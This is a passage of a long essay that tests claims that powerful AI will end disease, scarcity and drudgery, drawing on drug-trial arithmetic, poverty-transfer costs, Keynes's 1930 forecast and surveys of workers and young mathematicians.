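Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, thinks AI companies are working on the wrong part of the problem. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) uses past scientific progress as a rough stand-in for intelligence and asks whether more of it has led to more medicines. It mostly hasn't, since the number of new drugs per dollar of research has fallen for decades even as scientists' tools improved enormously. People in the industry call this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law of computing, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

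Eroom's law is good evidence that better science doesn't automatically bring more drugs. It is weaker evidence that science isn't the constraint, because companies may have found the easy drugs first, and regulators now ask for more proof. Teslo also notes that the decline has eased in the last decade, partly because knowledge of genetics helps companies choose better targets.

Her individual cases, in which researchers had already worked out the treatment, are harder to explain away. Doctors saved an infant known as baby KJ with a gene-editing treatment made for him alone. The scientists know how to do it again, but they can't easily treat the next child because manufacturing costs too much, partly due to regulatory requirements. Adaptimmune brought two important treatments for rare cancers to market but has struggled to survive because developing them cost so much.

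China's recent record shows that a country can move quickly in medicine without superintelligence. Over the past ten years, Chinese companies' share of the deals in which large Western drug companies buy rights to new medicines has risen from zero to more than half. Teslo credits faster trials for much of this rise. But other things changed in China over the same decade, such as the number of trained scientists, so we can't isolate the effect of trials.

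Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that science will depend on people's ability to "go out and gather the most useful observations of the universe". In his field, that can be slow. A company testing whether a drug lengthens a monkey's life has to wait for the monkey to die, and more computers won't shorten the wait.

### Better drugs and shorter trials

Defenders of the forecast can reasonably answer much of this by arguing that trials will change if AI finds drugs that work far better than today's.

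The arithmetic supports them. In a cancer trial that compares survival in two equal groups, the number of deaths needed to detect a real difference is roughly

deaths needed = 31.4 / (ln h)²

where h is the death rate on the new drug divided by the death rate on the old one. (This assumes the usual threshold for statistical significance and a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect.) A drug that cuts the death rate by 20% has an h of 0.8, and the trial needs about 630 deaths. A drug that cuts it by 60% has an h of 0.4, and about 37 deaths are enough. A much smaller trial can settle the question, and often much sooner.

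Amodei is right that weak drugs make trials slow, but his argument works best where people fall ill or die quickly. The COVID vaccines, his example, could be tested quickly because the virus was widespread. The Pfizer trial reached its main result after 170 cases among roughly 43,000 volunteers, and those cases took only a few months to appear. Even a perfect drug to prevent Alzheimer's would take longer to test, because researchers would have to give it to healthy people in their fifties or sixties and wait for enough of the comparison group to develop the disease.

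Safety testing sets another limit. To be 95% confident that a serious side effect occurs in fewer than one person in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case, however well the drug works. Patients dying of pancreatic cancer may reasonably accept a drug with less testing, but healthy people who would take a pill for thirty years should not.

AI could also reduce the number of failures. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, wants to double the number of promising drugs that the company can successfully test in late-stage trials. He says AI is already helping, though "this isn't solved in a day". If one in seven candidates now succeeds, a perfect success rate would produce about seven times as many new drugs from the same number of trials. That is still short of tenfold, and each drug would take as long as before. Amodei's forecast therefore also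 requires many more trials, along with the patients, doctors and money to run them.

### Biomarkers and robots

Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring a biomarker, something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. This has worked especially well for HIV. Once trials had shown that people with less virus in their blood stayed well, companies could test a new drug by measuring the virus for months instead of counting deaths for years. If AI found equally good biomarkers for cancer or ageing, it would remove much of the waiting time shown in the table above.

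A biomarker needs trials of its own before anyone can trust it. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a known sign of danger. A randomised trial then found that patients on the drugs died more often. In 2021 American regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, but the evidence that it helped patients was weak, and its maker abandoned it in 2024.

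This makes the argument for AI partly circular. A powerful AI could find biomarkers that make trials faster, but it would have to learn from trials that run at today's speed. Progress is still possible, as HIV shows, because each completed trial makes the next ones easier, but the speed-up would come late. If a disease's outcome takes ten years to appear, finding the first convincing biomarker might take most of Amodei's decade.

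In September 2026, TechSpot reported in *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger* that the drug, rentosertib, had shifted patients' "ageing clocks", which estimate biological age from measurements of the body. Griffin (2026), a doctor, writes in *The Arising* that breathing and safety remain the decisive tests. Nobody has shown that a drug which turns back an ageing clock makes people live longer, and finding out will take a long time.

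The other hope is that robots could run laboratories day and night. AI would then no longer have to wait for people to carry out experiments, and it could run thousands at once. Some laboratories already automate simple steps, but Kimmel thinks the rest will be difficult, since a robot would have to handle squirming newborn mice and notice by feel that an electrode is in the wrong place. A robot that followed its instructions perfectly could also keep producing bad results. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its projects.

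These are engineering problems, and a superintelligence might solve them faster than Kimmel expects. Robots would then give biologists far more data, which is what they most lack. The robots would help less with human trials, which take up most of the time needed to develop a treatment.

### The dispute over trial reform

Since so much depends on trials, both sides want to change them. Amodei expects many new treatments that "work really well out of the blue", and wants regulators to move the best candidates through trials quickly, without excessive scepticism. Zuckerberg has also asked the American government to streamline how it tests and approves treatments.

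Teslo also wants faster trials, but she disagrees with Amodei about what to change. Making a drug more likely to work does not make it quicker to prove that it works. A trial that tests whether patients stay free of cancer for five years still takes five years. Amodei would require less evidence from each trial, while Teslo would make early human trials easier to start, so that companies can run more of them and learn sooner what happens in people.

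Their disagreement depends on how well AI-discovered drugs will work. If AI soon produces cancer drugs that cut the death rate by 60%, Amodei's reform would save many lives, and small trials would be enough to catch most of the mistakes. If it produces many drugs that look excellent in computer predictions but work about as well as today's, the same reform would let many useless ones through. So far AI-discovered drugs have succeeded in phase II about as often as other drugs, which favours Teslo. Her reform would also be useful in either case, because more early trials would show which of them is right about the drugs and produce the human data that future AI systems need.

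### Treatments that already exist

Amodei is fairly optimistic that cures will reach the people who need them. He thinks people generally use drugs once they exist, which gives medicine an unusually good record compared with technologies such as nuclear power. He adds that wiping out infectious disease everywhere will depend on poverty and inequality.

Deaths from treatable disease are one way to check his optimism. *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk and colleagues, 2018) estimated that about 8.6 million people in 137 low- and middle-income countries died in a single year of conditions that good health care could have treated. Cancer kills a similar number worldwide, nearly ten million a year, but scientists have already found treatments for the conditions in the study.

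Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, though antibiotics have been able to cure it since the 1950s. Drugs for high blood pressure are old, effective and very cheap, yet about four in five people with the condition do not have it under control. HIV is a more hopeful case. Effective treatment arrived in 1996, but millions died in the roughly ten years before it reached large numbers of people in Africa. Campaigners and governments first had to force down the price and find the money. Some thirty million people now take the treatment.

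Amodei's claim is therefore true of people with good health care but much less true of everyone else. New cures are likely to follow the same pattern, at least at first, because many of those he expects would be harder to deliver than a course of antibiotics. CAR-T cancer therapy, for example, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars per patient and needs a specialist hospital.

AI might also help with delivery. Of the 8.6 million deaths, Kruk and colleagues attributed about 5 million to poor care and 3.6 million to people not using health care. A system that helped nurses with diagnosis and treatment might save some of the 5 million, but it would do little for people who can't reach a clinic or pay for the medicine. Constantin reports that Anthropic's founders point to their work with the World Health Organization. If that work reduced deaths from tuberculosis or high blood pressure, the reduction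 would be better evidence that AI's benefits reach poor patients than any number of new molecules would be.

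## Testing the claim about scarcity

Advocates who promise an end to scarcity may mean any of three things, and more intelligence would help much more with some than with others.

- Absolute poverty is a lack of food, shelter, clean water and other basics. Many countries have already ended it, so it is certainly possible to end. It is less clear that intelligence is what the remaining countries lack.
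- The general limit on goods is the fact that there isn't enough of everything for everyone to have all they would like. More intelligence could push this limit back a long way, but could not remove it, because land, energy and matter are finite.
- Positional goods are goods that people value because others have less of them, such as rank or the best view. No amount of intelligence could make these plentiful for all.

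Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* describes a "post-scarcity" world in which AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* calls the label slightly misleading, since land would still be limited and people would still want tickets to the hottest events. The article cites the economist Fred Hirsch, who argued in 1977 that as people get richer, positional goods make up more of what they want, so they spend more time and money competing for them. If parents all hire tutors to win the same university places, they end up roughly where they started, with less money. Bostrom notes that people in this kind of competition would be better off if everyone agreed to stop, but each family would gain by breaking the agreement.

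An economy could therefore grow enormously while a shrinking share of the growth met material needs. The argument from scarcity for building superintelligence is strongest when "scarcity" means poverty.

### How AI would make things cheap

The usual account of abundance has four steps.

1. AI and robots take over work that employers now pay people to do.
2. Running them costs much less than paying salaries, so labour costs fall.
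3. Companies compete for customers, so prices fall too.
4. AI also does research, including research on better AI and robots, so each improvement brings the next one sooner and growth speeds up.

Labour accounts for more of a product's price than the wages its maker pays, because the machines used also took labour to make. Suppose half the price of a chair pays for labour, 30% for machines, and 20% for land and raw materials. If the cost of every machine divides up in the same way, including the machines that make other machines, labour accounts for about 71% of the chair's price. Free labour would make the chair that much cheaper, but the land and timber would still cost money. They would cost more than before if people responded by buying more chairs, though designers might find ways to use less timber.

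Prices also will not fall much unless companies compete. If a lawyer charges $1,000 for a contract and only one company has an AI that can write it for $1, that company can charge $900 and keep $899 of it, so the buyer saves only $100.

Faster growth would matter most in the long run. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, but at the 20% Amodei hopes for in poor countries, it would double in less than four years. AI can speed up research on AI, but someone still has to build the chip factories and power stations. The speed-up formula applies to a whole economy as well as to developing a drug, so the slowest necessary step limits growth.

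### What stays expensive

Land is the clearest case. If everyone in London became twice as rich, they would have twice as much money to bid for the same houses, and much of the gain would go to the owners. The Economist suggests that housing could absorb a lot of the new wealth if people had powerful AI but had not settled space. Building more homes would help, but neighbours and councils have to permit it, and they rarely object because of design costs.

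The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries thousands of times as much energy as people use, so energy supply depends mainly on how quickly people can build panels, cables and power stations, and get permission for them. Getting materials can also be slow, as a new copper mine often takes more than ten years to open.

Some services also stay slow, either because AI can't do them or because people want a human to do them. In a simple example, an economy has 100 hours of labour a day and two products, goods and care. An hour of work makes one unit of either, and people spend 50 hours on each. AI then makes it possible to produce 100 units of goods in an hour, while a unit of care still takes an hour. The result depends on how willing people are to take more goods instead of more care.

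| | Before AI | After, if people want equal amounts of goods and care | After, if people keep spending half their money on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on goods | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Hours spent on care | 50 | 99 | 50 |
| Units of goods | 50 | 99 | 5,000 |
| Units of care | 50 | 99 | 50 |
| Care's share of spending | 50% | 99% | 50% |

People who want equal amounts of goods and care get nearly twice as much of both. They could never get more than twice as much, because even free goods would leave only 100 hours for care. Nearly all their spending now goes on care, which did not improve. People who keep spending half on each get a hundred times as many goods but no more care. They would be ten times better off as measured by the geometric mean, a common way of averaging the two.

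Food is closer to the first pattern. In 1900 about four in ten American workers farmed, and now fewer than two in a hundred do. Americans spent the savings on other things instead of eating twenty times as much. Those things included medicine and education, where costs have risen. Economists call this rise Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. He pointed out that a string quartet still needs four players, and their pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere.

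A defender of superintelligence can reply that a system able to do every job would leave no slow sector. This is a good answer for services such as accounting, where clients mainly care about the result. It is less convincing for nursing when patients want a human nurse, and it doesn't address the scarcity of land.

### Keynes's forecast

In 1930, with Britain in a slump, the economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, probably the most famous forecast of an end to scarcity. He blamed the slump partly on "technological unemployment", which happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected this to be temporary, and thought invention and compound interest would eventually solve the "economic problem", his term for the struggle for subsistence.

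To show the power of compound interest, Keynes took about £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth invested from the treasure Francis Drake stole from Spain in 1580. At 3¼% a year, he wrote, it would have grown into the whole £4 billion of Britain's foreign investments. (Over 350 years it actually comes to about £3 billion, which is still impressive.)

In 1930, Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. A world war began nine years later and the world's population has quadrupled since 1930, but his prediction was still correct. With four years left, income per head has risen roughly fivefold in Britain and sevenfold in the United States.

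Keynes's forecast about work was much less accurate. He suggested people might share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mostly because they would be unhappy with nothing to do. According to The Economist, the average working week in rich countries has fallen from more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to just under 40.

Both forecasts depended on Keynes's distinction between two kinds of need. He called needs absolute if people feel them whatever their neighbours have, and relative if satisfying them makes people feel superior to their neighbours. He accepted that relative needs might have no limit, because they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon, and then to prefer spending their energy on other things.

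The distinction is still useful, but Keynes underestimated how much absolute needs would grow. Nobody in 1930 could need kidney dialysis, because it did not exist, but a patient with kidney failure now needs it regardless of what other people have. New medicine creates new absolute needs, so success in curing disease could prolong this kind of scarcity.

An average Briton who worked fifteen hours a week today would earn, very roughly, twice the average income of 1930. Few people choose to work so little. Some want what their neighbours have, and many couldn't pay the rent, because housing did not become cheap as clothes and radios did. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012) adds that Keynes did not foresee how much of the productivity gains since the 1980s would go to the well-off. That helps explain why ordinary workers did not cut their hours, but it doesn't explain why so many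 rich people work long hours.

### The price of ending extreme poverty

Keynes wrote that it would remain "reasonable to be economically purposive for others" after people had enough for themselves. Rich countries arguably reached that point some time ago, so poverty elsewhere is a good test of whether ending scarcity requires more intelligence or something else.

The World Bank (2026) counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. It estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world's population, were extremely poor in 2024, and projects that the share will be 9.8% in 2026.

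Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, worked out how much money governments would have to hand out to bring the extreme poverty rate down to 1%. If governments knew exactly how poor each household was, they could top up every income to the poverty line for about 0.08% of world GDP. But household surveys usually cover less than one person in ten thousand, and people might lie if their answers decided who got money, so governments have to guess how poor each household is from things they can check, such as what a house is made of.

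The economists used surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's extremely poor people, to find the cheapest rule for turning such clues into payments. Applying it in those countries would cost $170 billion a year. That is 5.5 times what the same reduction in poverty would cost with perfect information, but only 19% of the cost of paying everyone a basic income at the poverty line. They estimate that applying this approach worldwide would cost $318 billion a year, or 0.3% of world GDP.

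This figure uses the World Bank's older poverty line of $2.15 a day. In the 23 countries, reaching the newer $3 line costs 1.6 times as much. If the same ratio held everywhere, the total would be about $510 billion.

Five companies expect to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon accounts for $220 billion, Alphabet for up to $205 billion, Microsoft for about $170 billion, Meta for up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, for up to $88 billion. Not all of this is for AI, but about three-fifths of the total would cover the higher estimate for a year.

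The comparison is limited because the companies expect to earn their money back, while the transfers would have to continue every year. Sending the money may also be difficult. The average country in the sample would need transfers worth 11% of its GDP, compared with the 5% it received in foreign aid in 2023. Inflows that large could push up its exchange rate and make its exports harder to sell. The estimate also assumes that the money wouldn't be taken from programmes that already help the poor.

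But none of these problems requires a scientific discovery. Sahoo and colleagues note that the world spends about seven times as much on alcohol as the transfers would cost, and that rich countries could clearly afford most or all of that cost. The obstacle is unwillingness to pay. Intelligence could lower the cost by identifying poor households more accurately, at best from 0.3% of GDP to 0.08%. Researchers have already used machine learning and mobile phone records to target aid, so even this saving doesn't obviously need a superintelligence.

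Conflict is a harder obstacle, because a militia that stops a cash payment from reaching a village could probably stop a shipment of robots too. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) finds that more than half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing, often because of conflict and weak governance. *Banco Mundial* (Crónica Viva, 2026) reports a World Bank projection that by 2030, 87% of the extremely poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by fragility and conflict, or in both.

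### The case for growth

Economic growth, rather than transfers, ended most poverty in the past. Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025) estimates that 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990 and that the number has since fallen by 1.5 billion, mainly because countries such as China, India and Indonesia grew quickly. By contrast, Madagascar's income per head is about the same as in 1950 and below the poverty line, so sharing it equally would leave everyone in extreme poverty.

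*How Poverty Fell* (Armentano, Niehaus and Vogl, 2025) reaches the same conclusion from surveys of individual households in five countries that account for 70% of the global fall in poverty since 1990. Transfers did not play the main part in any of the five countries, and households left poverty "largely on their own". In rural India, 57% of poor households escaped poverty over the period studied. Many households also became poor, including 34% of those in Mexico that were not poor at the start.

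This evidence shows that growth reduces poverty, but not that large transfers would fail, because nobody has tried them on this scale. Transfers may even produce growth. In a Kenyan experiment that Sahoo and colleagues cite, village economies expanded by $2.50 for every dollar given. The history only partly supports building superintelligence, since China grew largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. If Madagascar has not adopted that technology in seventy years, better technology may not be what it needs most.

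Amodei could answer that powerful AI would advise governments and run businesses as well as invent things. If it produced growth of 20% a year, and the poor shared in it equally, someone living on $1.95 a day would pass the $3 line in less than two and a half years. At 2% a year, it would take nearly twenty-two. No plausible transfer programme would raise incomes as much over a lifetime as growth of 20% a year would, so the possible gain is very large, even if the chance of it is small.

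Recent experience suggests that the poor will not share equally in the gains from growth. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that average consumption worldwide has risen by about 70% since 1990, but by only 10% among the extremely poor, from $1.80 to $1.95 a day. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because anyone who passes $3 a day leaves the group and no longer counts towards its average. The regional figures are more informative. In sub-Saharan Africa, poorer households gained faster than richer ones between 2000 and 2019, though growth was slow. Since 2019 the poorest have gained almost nothing. Growth seems to reach poor people when it happens where they live, but growth in California may not reach them.

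### Who gets the income

The United States is the obvious place to look for early signs of abundance, and the most visible sign so far is investment. In the third quarter of 2026, all of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez lists except Microsoft spent more cash on buildings and equipment than their businesses brought in. This spending gives income to builders and chipmakers, but it doesn't show that AI is making goods cheaper or workers more productive.

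Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of the country's income, and that share has slowly fallen since about 1970. The decline is consistent with AI replacing labour, but it is weak evidence because it began decades before today's AI. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily mean less pay. If an economy grows by 4% while labour's share falls from 50% to 49%, total pay still rises by about 2%.

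Workers could end up poorer if labour's share of income keeps falling. Suppose AI makes an economy ten times larger but cuts labour's share from 50% to 2%. Total wages would fall by 60%. Lower prices would make up for some of the loss, but people with no income couldn't buy even very cheap food, and the owners of land, chips and power stations would bid up the price of whatever stayed scarce.

Optimists and pessimists about jobs can both be right. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from their podcast interviews, and the two conclusions contradicted each other in only 37% of the pairs about employment, compared with 82% of those about existential risk.

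Replacing the lost wages would be easy to afford. In an economy ten times larger, a payment worth 5% of national income would equal everything workers earned before. Governments could raise it through taxes, or own shares in the companies and pay everyone a dividend. Norway similarly invests its oil profits in a public fund that helps pay for services, but other countries with oil have let a small elite keep most of the money.

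The problem is harder than it looks from the arithmetic, for two reasons. First, workers today have leverage because they can strike and governments depend on their taxes. People whose labour nobody needs would have to rely on their votes or on the owners' generosity. Second, Malawi cannot tax a data centre in Texas. An American basic income would help most of the people whose poverty makes the argument from scarcity persuasive only if Americans chose to send some of it abroad, and their record on the 0.3% of GDP is not encouraging.

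### Abundance and conflicts over values

Some people hope that abundance would also make it easier for those with different values to live together. A town that has to choose between a hospital wing and a park will disappoint some residents, but it could build both if it were ten times richer. Similarly, with enough land and energy, a religious community, a group of conservationists and a city of hedonists might each get nearly everything they want. They might then have less reason to fight and more to lose by fighting.

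This seems right for disputes about budgets, but it is less helpful when people care about what others do. Someone who believes that abortion is murder will not accept it because there is plenty of everything, and someone who thinks factory farming is an atrocity will still object to it even if she has all the vegetables she wants. Abundance might help indirectly, for example if cultivated meat became cheaper than chicken, but only where a new product removes the reason for the disagreement.

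Other conflicts are over things that nobody can make more of, such as political power or a holy site that two religions claim. Some goals also have no natural limit. A person who wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy minds would always have a use for the resources someone else was using.

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, which gives the hope some support. But war also causes poverty, as Mahler's figures suggest, so the correlation overstates how much wealth alone would reduce war. Where fighting keeps people poor, some peace would probably have to come before abundance.

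## Testing the claim about drudgery

Whether a task counts as drudgery depends on the person doing it. A retired teacher may bake bread for pleasure, but the same work is drudgery for a baker who gets up at three every morning and would gladly stop if the bread still got made and the wages still came.

Hard work is not always drudgery. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* quotes a man with forty years in a trade who calls coming home tired from a productive day, and seeing his family succeed, "the greatest reward ever". Much drudgery, such as laundry, is unpaid, and most jobs combine drudgery with work people value, as well as pay, company and social standing. The argument therefore depends on machines taking over the drudgery without also taking away these benefits.

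Suppose an office has eight clerks who each work 40 hours a week and would gladly be rid of 15 of those hours. If an AI takes over all 15, at least four outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | Clerks employed | Hours each | Effect on the clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter week | 8 | 25 | Same pay, 15 more hours of free time |
| Better work | 8 | 40 | All their hours go to work they value |
| New chores | 8 | 40 | They spend 15 hours checking the AI's output |
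| Layoffs | 5 | 40 | Five have better jobs and three have none |

Advocates promise a shorter working week or better work. But the AI is equally capable in all four rows, so making it more intelligent would not by itself bring about these outcomes, which depend on employers, unions and governments.

Some tedious work also teaches people things. A junior lawyer may long to stop reading contracts all night, but that may also be how she learns to spot a bad clause. If so, she would not gain that skill if an AI read the contracts for her. Brink Lindsey, who writes about the problems of affluent societies, describes this as a trade-off between convenience and capability. People hand over tasks to free up time for things that matter, but many of those things take patient practice.

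### The tasks workers would hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what workers want from AI. It surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 tasks that people do on a computer. Workers first talked about their jobs in a recorded interview, and thought about how much they enjoyed each task and whether they might lose their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI to do the task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

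The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Enthusiasm was rare, with only about 7% of tasks averaging 4 or more. Among workers at least moderately in favour, 69% wanted to free up time for more valuable work, 47% said the task was repetitive and 26% found it stressful. In arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks averaged above 3, and several people said they wanted AI to help with the tedious parts but not to create the content.

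The 46% figure probably understates how much of this work is drudgery, because workers who hate a task may still give automating it a low rating if they think their job might disappear with it. Shao and colleagues did find lower ratings where workers feared for their jobs, though the correlation was weak (−0.22). The most common reason workers gave for wanting automation suggests that many of them want better work more than less work.

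Workers' wishes for automation correlated only weakly (0.17) with AI experts' ratings of what AI could currently do. When the researchers matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks, 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers were less keen to hand over.

In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues asked what makes people want to give up a task. They had 202 American workers rate how pointless 171 tasks felt, using a scale based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". A task rated one standard deviation more pointless than average, which usually means more pointless than about five in six of the others, scored 0.39 points higher on a five-point question about automation. Workers also thought AI would need less of their help with such tasks. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests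 highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less so.

If a task is pointless, an employer can stop asking for it without using AI. But Ghia and colleagues note that a task can feel pointless and still matter, for example because it keeps an organisation accountable. Recording vital signs is tedious, but the doctor on the next shift needs them. AI could take over this kind of drudgery and still produce the records people need.

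People make similar distinctions at home. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel arrangements than mental or physical health, and less willing to automate a task if they thought this would make life less fulfilling. Many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say.

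People would like AI to take over plenty of drudgery, but AI is also good at work they enjoy. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared those of the same 171 tasks that AI is likely to affect with those it is not. Workers associated the affected tasks more with creativity, happiness and freedom, while the less affected ones involved more personal contact and emotional awareness. These findings indicate a risk but don't measure harm, because the study estimated AI's reach from patents, and an AI that speeds up a creative task may leave the enjoyable part to the worker.

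### Young mathematicians

Mathematics is the clearest case so far of AI doing work that people love. In a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, AI experts judged that only two occupations, mathematicians and aerospace engineers, would need continuous human involvement in most tasks. About eighteen months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Even before that proof, three graduate students at MIT had surveyed early-career mathematicians about AI. They received 268 replies from nearly 60 institutions and published the results in October 2026. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports that about 70% thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since mid-July, while 9% thought they were more likely to stay. And 77% felt less motivated to do research. Of those who gave a view on using AI in their research, 55% disliked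 it and 31% liked it.

Many young mathematicians use AI anyway. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that among those who described their use, 85% searched the literature with AI, 68% looked for errors and 54% proved particular results. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), more than 60% of those using AI pay for it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on it, often because they fear falling behind. Some have stopped talking about unfinished work in case a colleague uses AI to finish it first.

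The respondents were volunteers, and unhappy mathematicians may have been more likely to reply. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes conversations with more than twenty mathematicians in Philadelphia, many of whom were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool for someone at his career stage. He uses it to prove theorems, but also for administration and proofreading exams, which are closer to the drudgery advocates have in mind.

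It is hard to tell how much of the unhappiness comes from losing the work and how much from losing the career. About 76% expected AI to make a permanent academic post harder to get, which could explain some of it. But a similar share of those who answered said they would be unhappy if an AI solved a problem they had worked on. Asking mathematicians who already have permanent posts would help separate the two. If they were just as unhappy, even with their salaries safe and the theorem proved, then finding proofs is the opposite of drudgery for them.

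Etingof and Gerovitch argue in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that mathematicians will still be needed to understand, judge and explain what AI discovers. That may well be right, and some will enjoy that work. But someone who became a mathematician to find proofs might reasonably feel that she had been given a different job.

### Work done by hand

Much drudgery is physical. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people spend 16.4 billion hours a day on unpaid care and housework, equivalent to two billion people working eight hours a day. Women do about three-quarters of it. Some of this work is looking after loved ones, so not all of it is drudgery, but a lot of it is cooking, cleaning and carrying. Shao and colleagues excluded physical robots from their study, so their figures don't apply to this work.

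AI has advanced fastest in writing, code and mathematics, which involve no physical work. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this pattern in the 1980s. Computers could already play board games like skilled adults, but researchers struggled to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

A superintelligence would probably design better robots and learn to control them, which could bring household robots years earlier. But cleaning a bathroom does not require a mind that outperforms the best humans in practically every field, since people do it well without special training. A less powerful AI would be enough once engineers could build it a cheap, safe and dexterous body.

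Someone would then have to make the robots. The world has roughly two billion households, and its car factories produce about ninety million vehicles a year. If robot factories matched that rate, making one robot per household would take about 22 years. A superintelligence might design much faster factories, but people would still need to be able to afford the robots.

Some of the worst drudgery has long had a remedy. In 2016 UNICEF estimated that women and girls spend 200 million hours a day collecting water. They need a pipe or a nearby well. The main obstacles are money and government, as with the cash payments that could end most extreme poverty.

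### What AI has done to hours and pay

The best evidence on working hours comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official employment records. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect. The surveys covered 7,000 workplaces and took place in late 2023 and 2024. Some employers encouraged chatbot use and others did not, so the economists could compare how pay and hours changed in each group.

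Workers estimated that chatbots saved them 3% of their time on average, or a little over an hour in a standard Danish week of 37 hours. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant change in earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. They could rule out average effects larger than 1%, or about 22 minutes a week, so most of the saved hour did not become a shorter week.

The updated version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), again found no effect, and ruled out changes of more than 2% two years after the launch of ChatGPT. This was also true of intensive users and of workers who reported large gains. The content of the jobs did change, as employers reorganised tasks and added new ones, such as overseeing the AI.

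Recorded hours could miss some relief, because someone who finishes a report early and takes a longer lunch gains free time that payroll records don't show. The Danish study also covers a period when people mostly used AI by asking a chatbot questions. By late 2026, AI agents were doing whole projects, so its results are better evidence about where saved time goes than about how much time AI will save.

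Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied what people did with the time. From April to December 2025 they spent two days a week at an American technology company with about 200 employees and conducted about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Counts writes in the university's account that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked.

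The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes their description of how this happened. People ran several agents at once, wrote code by hand while an AI produced another version, and took up long-postponed jobs because the AI could do them in the background. Willison recognises the pattern from his own work and finds it exhausting.

This was one company, in an industry full of people who like new tools, and the researchers had no comparison group without AI. Longer hours are also not necessarily drudgery. An engineer who stays late because she can finally build something she has wanted for years may enjoy it. But an employer who sees everyone doing more may come to expect it, and then the extra work is no longer a choice. Anthropic's experience suggests that drudgery could also return as code review, which few people enjoy doing all day. Human review became the bottleneck there once Claude was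 writing most of the code.

Companies have so far attributed few layoffs to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's December 2026 article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the total for those three and a half years equals about four days of layoffs and dismissals at that rate. The count relies on companies' own explanations, and they may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It also leaves out any hiring that companies avoid by using AI.

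Workers are more worried than those numbers would suggest. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of American workers fear technology will make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year.

### Washing machines and clean shirts

Altman and Pachocki compared AI to the arrival of electricity in a rural town, an example historians have studied closely. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why American housewives were still so busy after a century of labour-saving machines.

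Part of her answer is that the machines often saved someone else's labour. Stoves that burned less wood, and later gas, spared men and boys from chopping and carrying fuel, while women went on cooking. Washing machines replaced laundresses and commercial laundries, so some families that had paid others to do their washing went back to doing it at home. Standards also rose, and once shirts were easy to wash, people expected a clean one every day. Cars ended grocers' deliveries, and mothers took on the driving.

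Time diaries support her. In *Time Spent in Housework* (1974), Joann Vanek found that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, when nearly all of them had electricity and running water.

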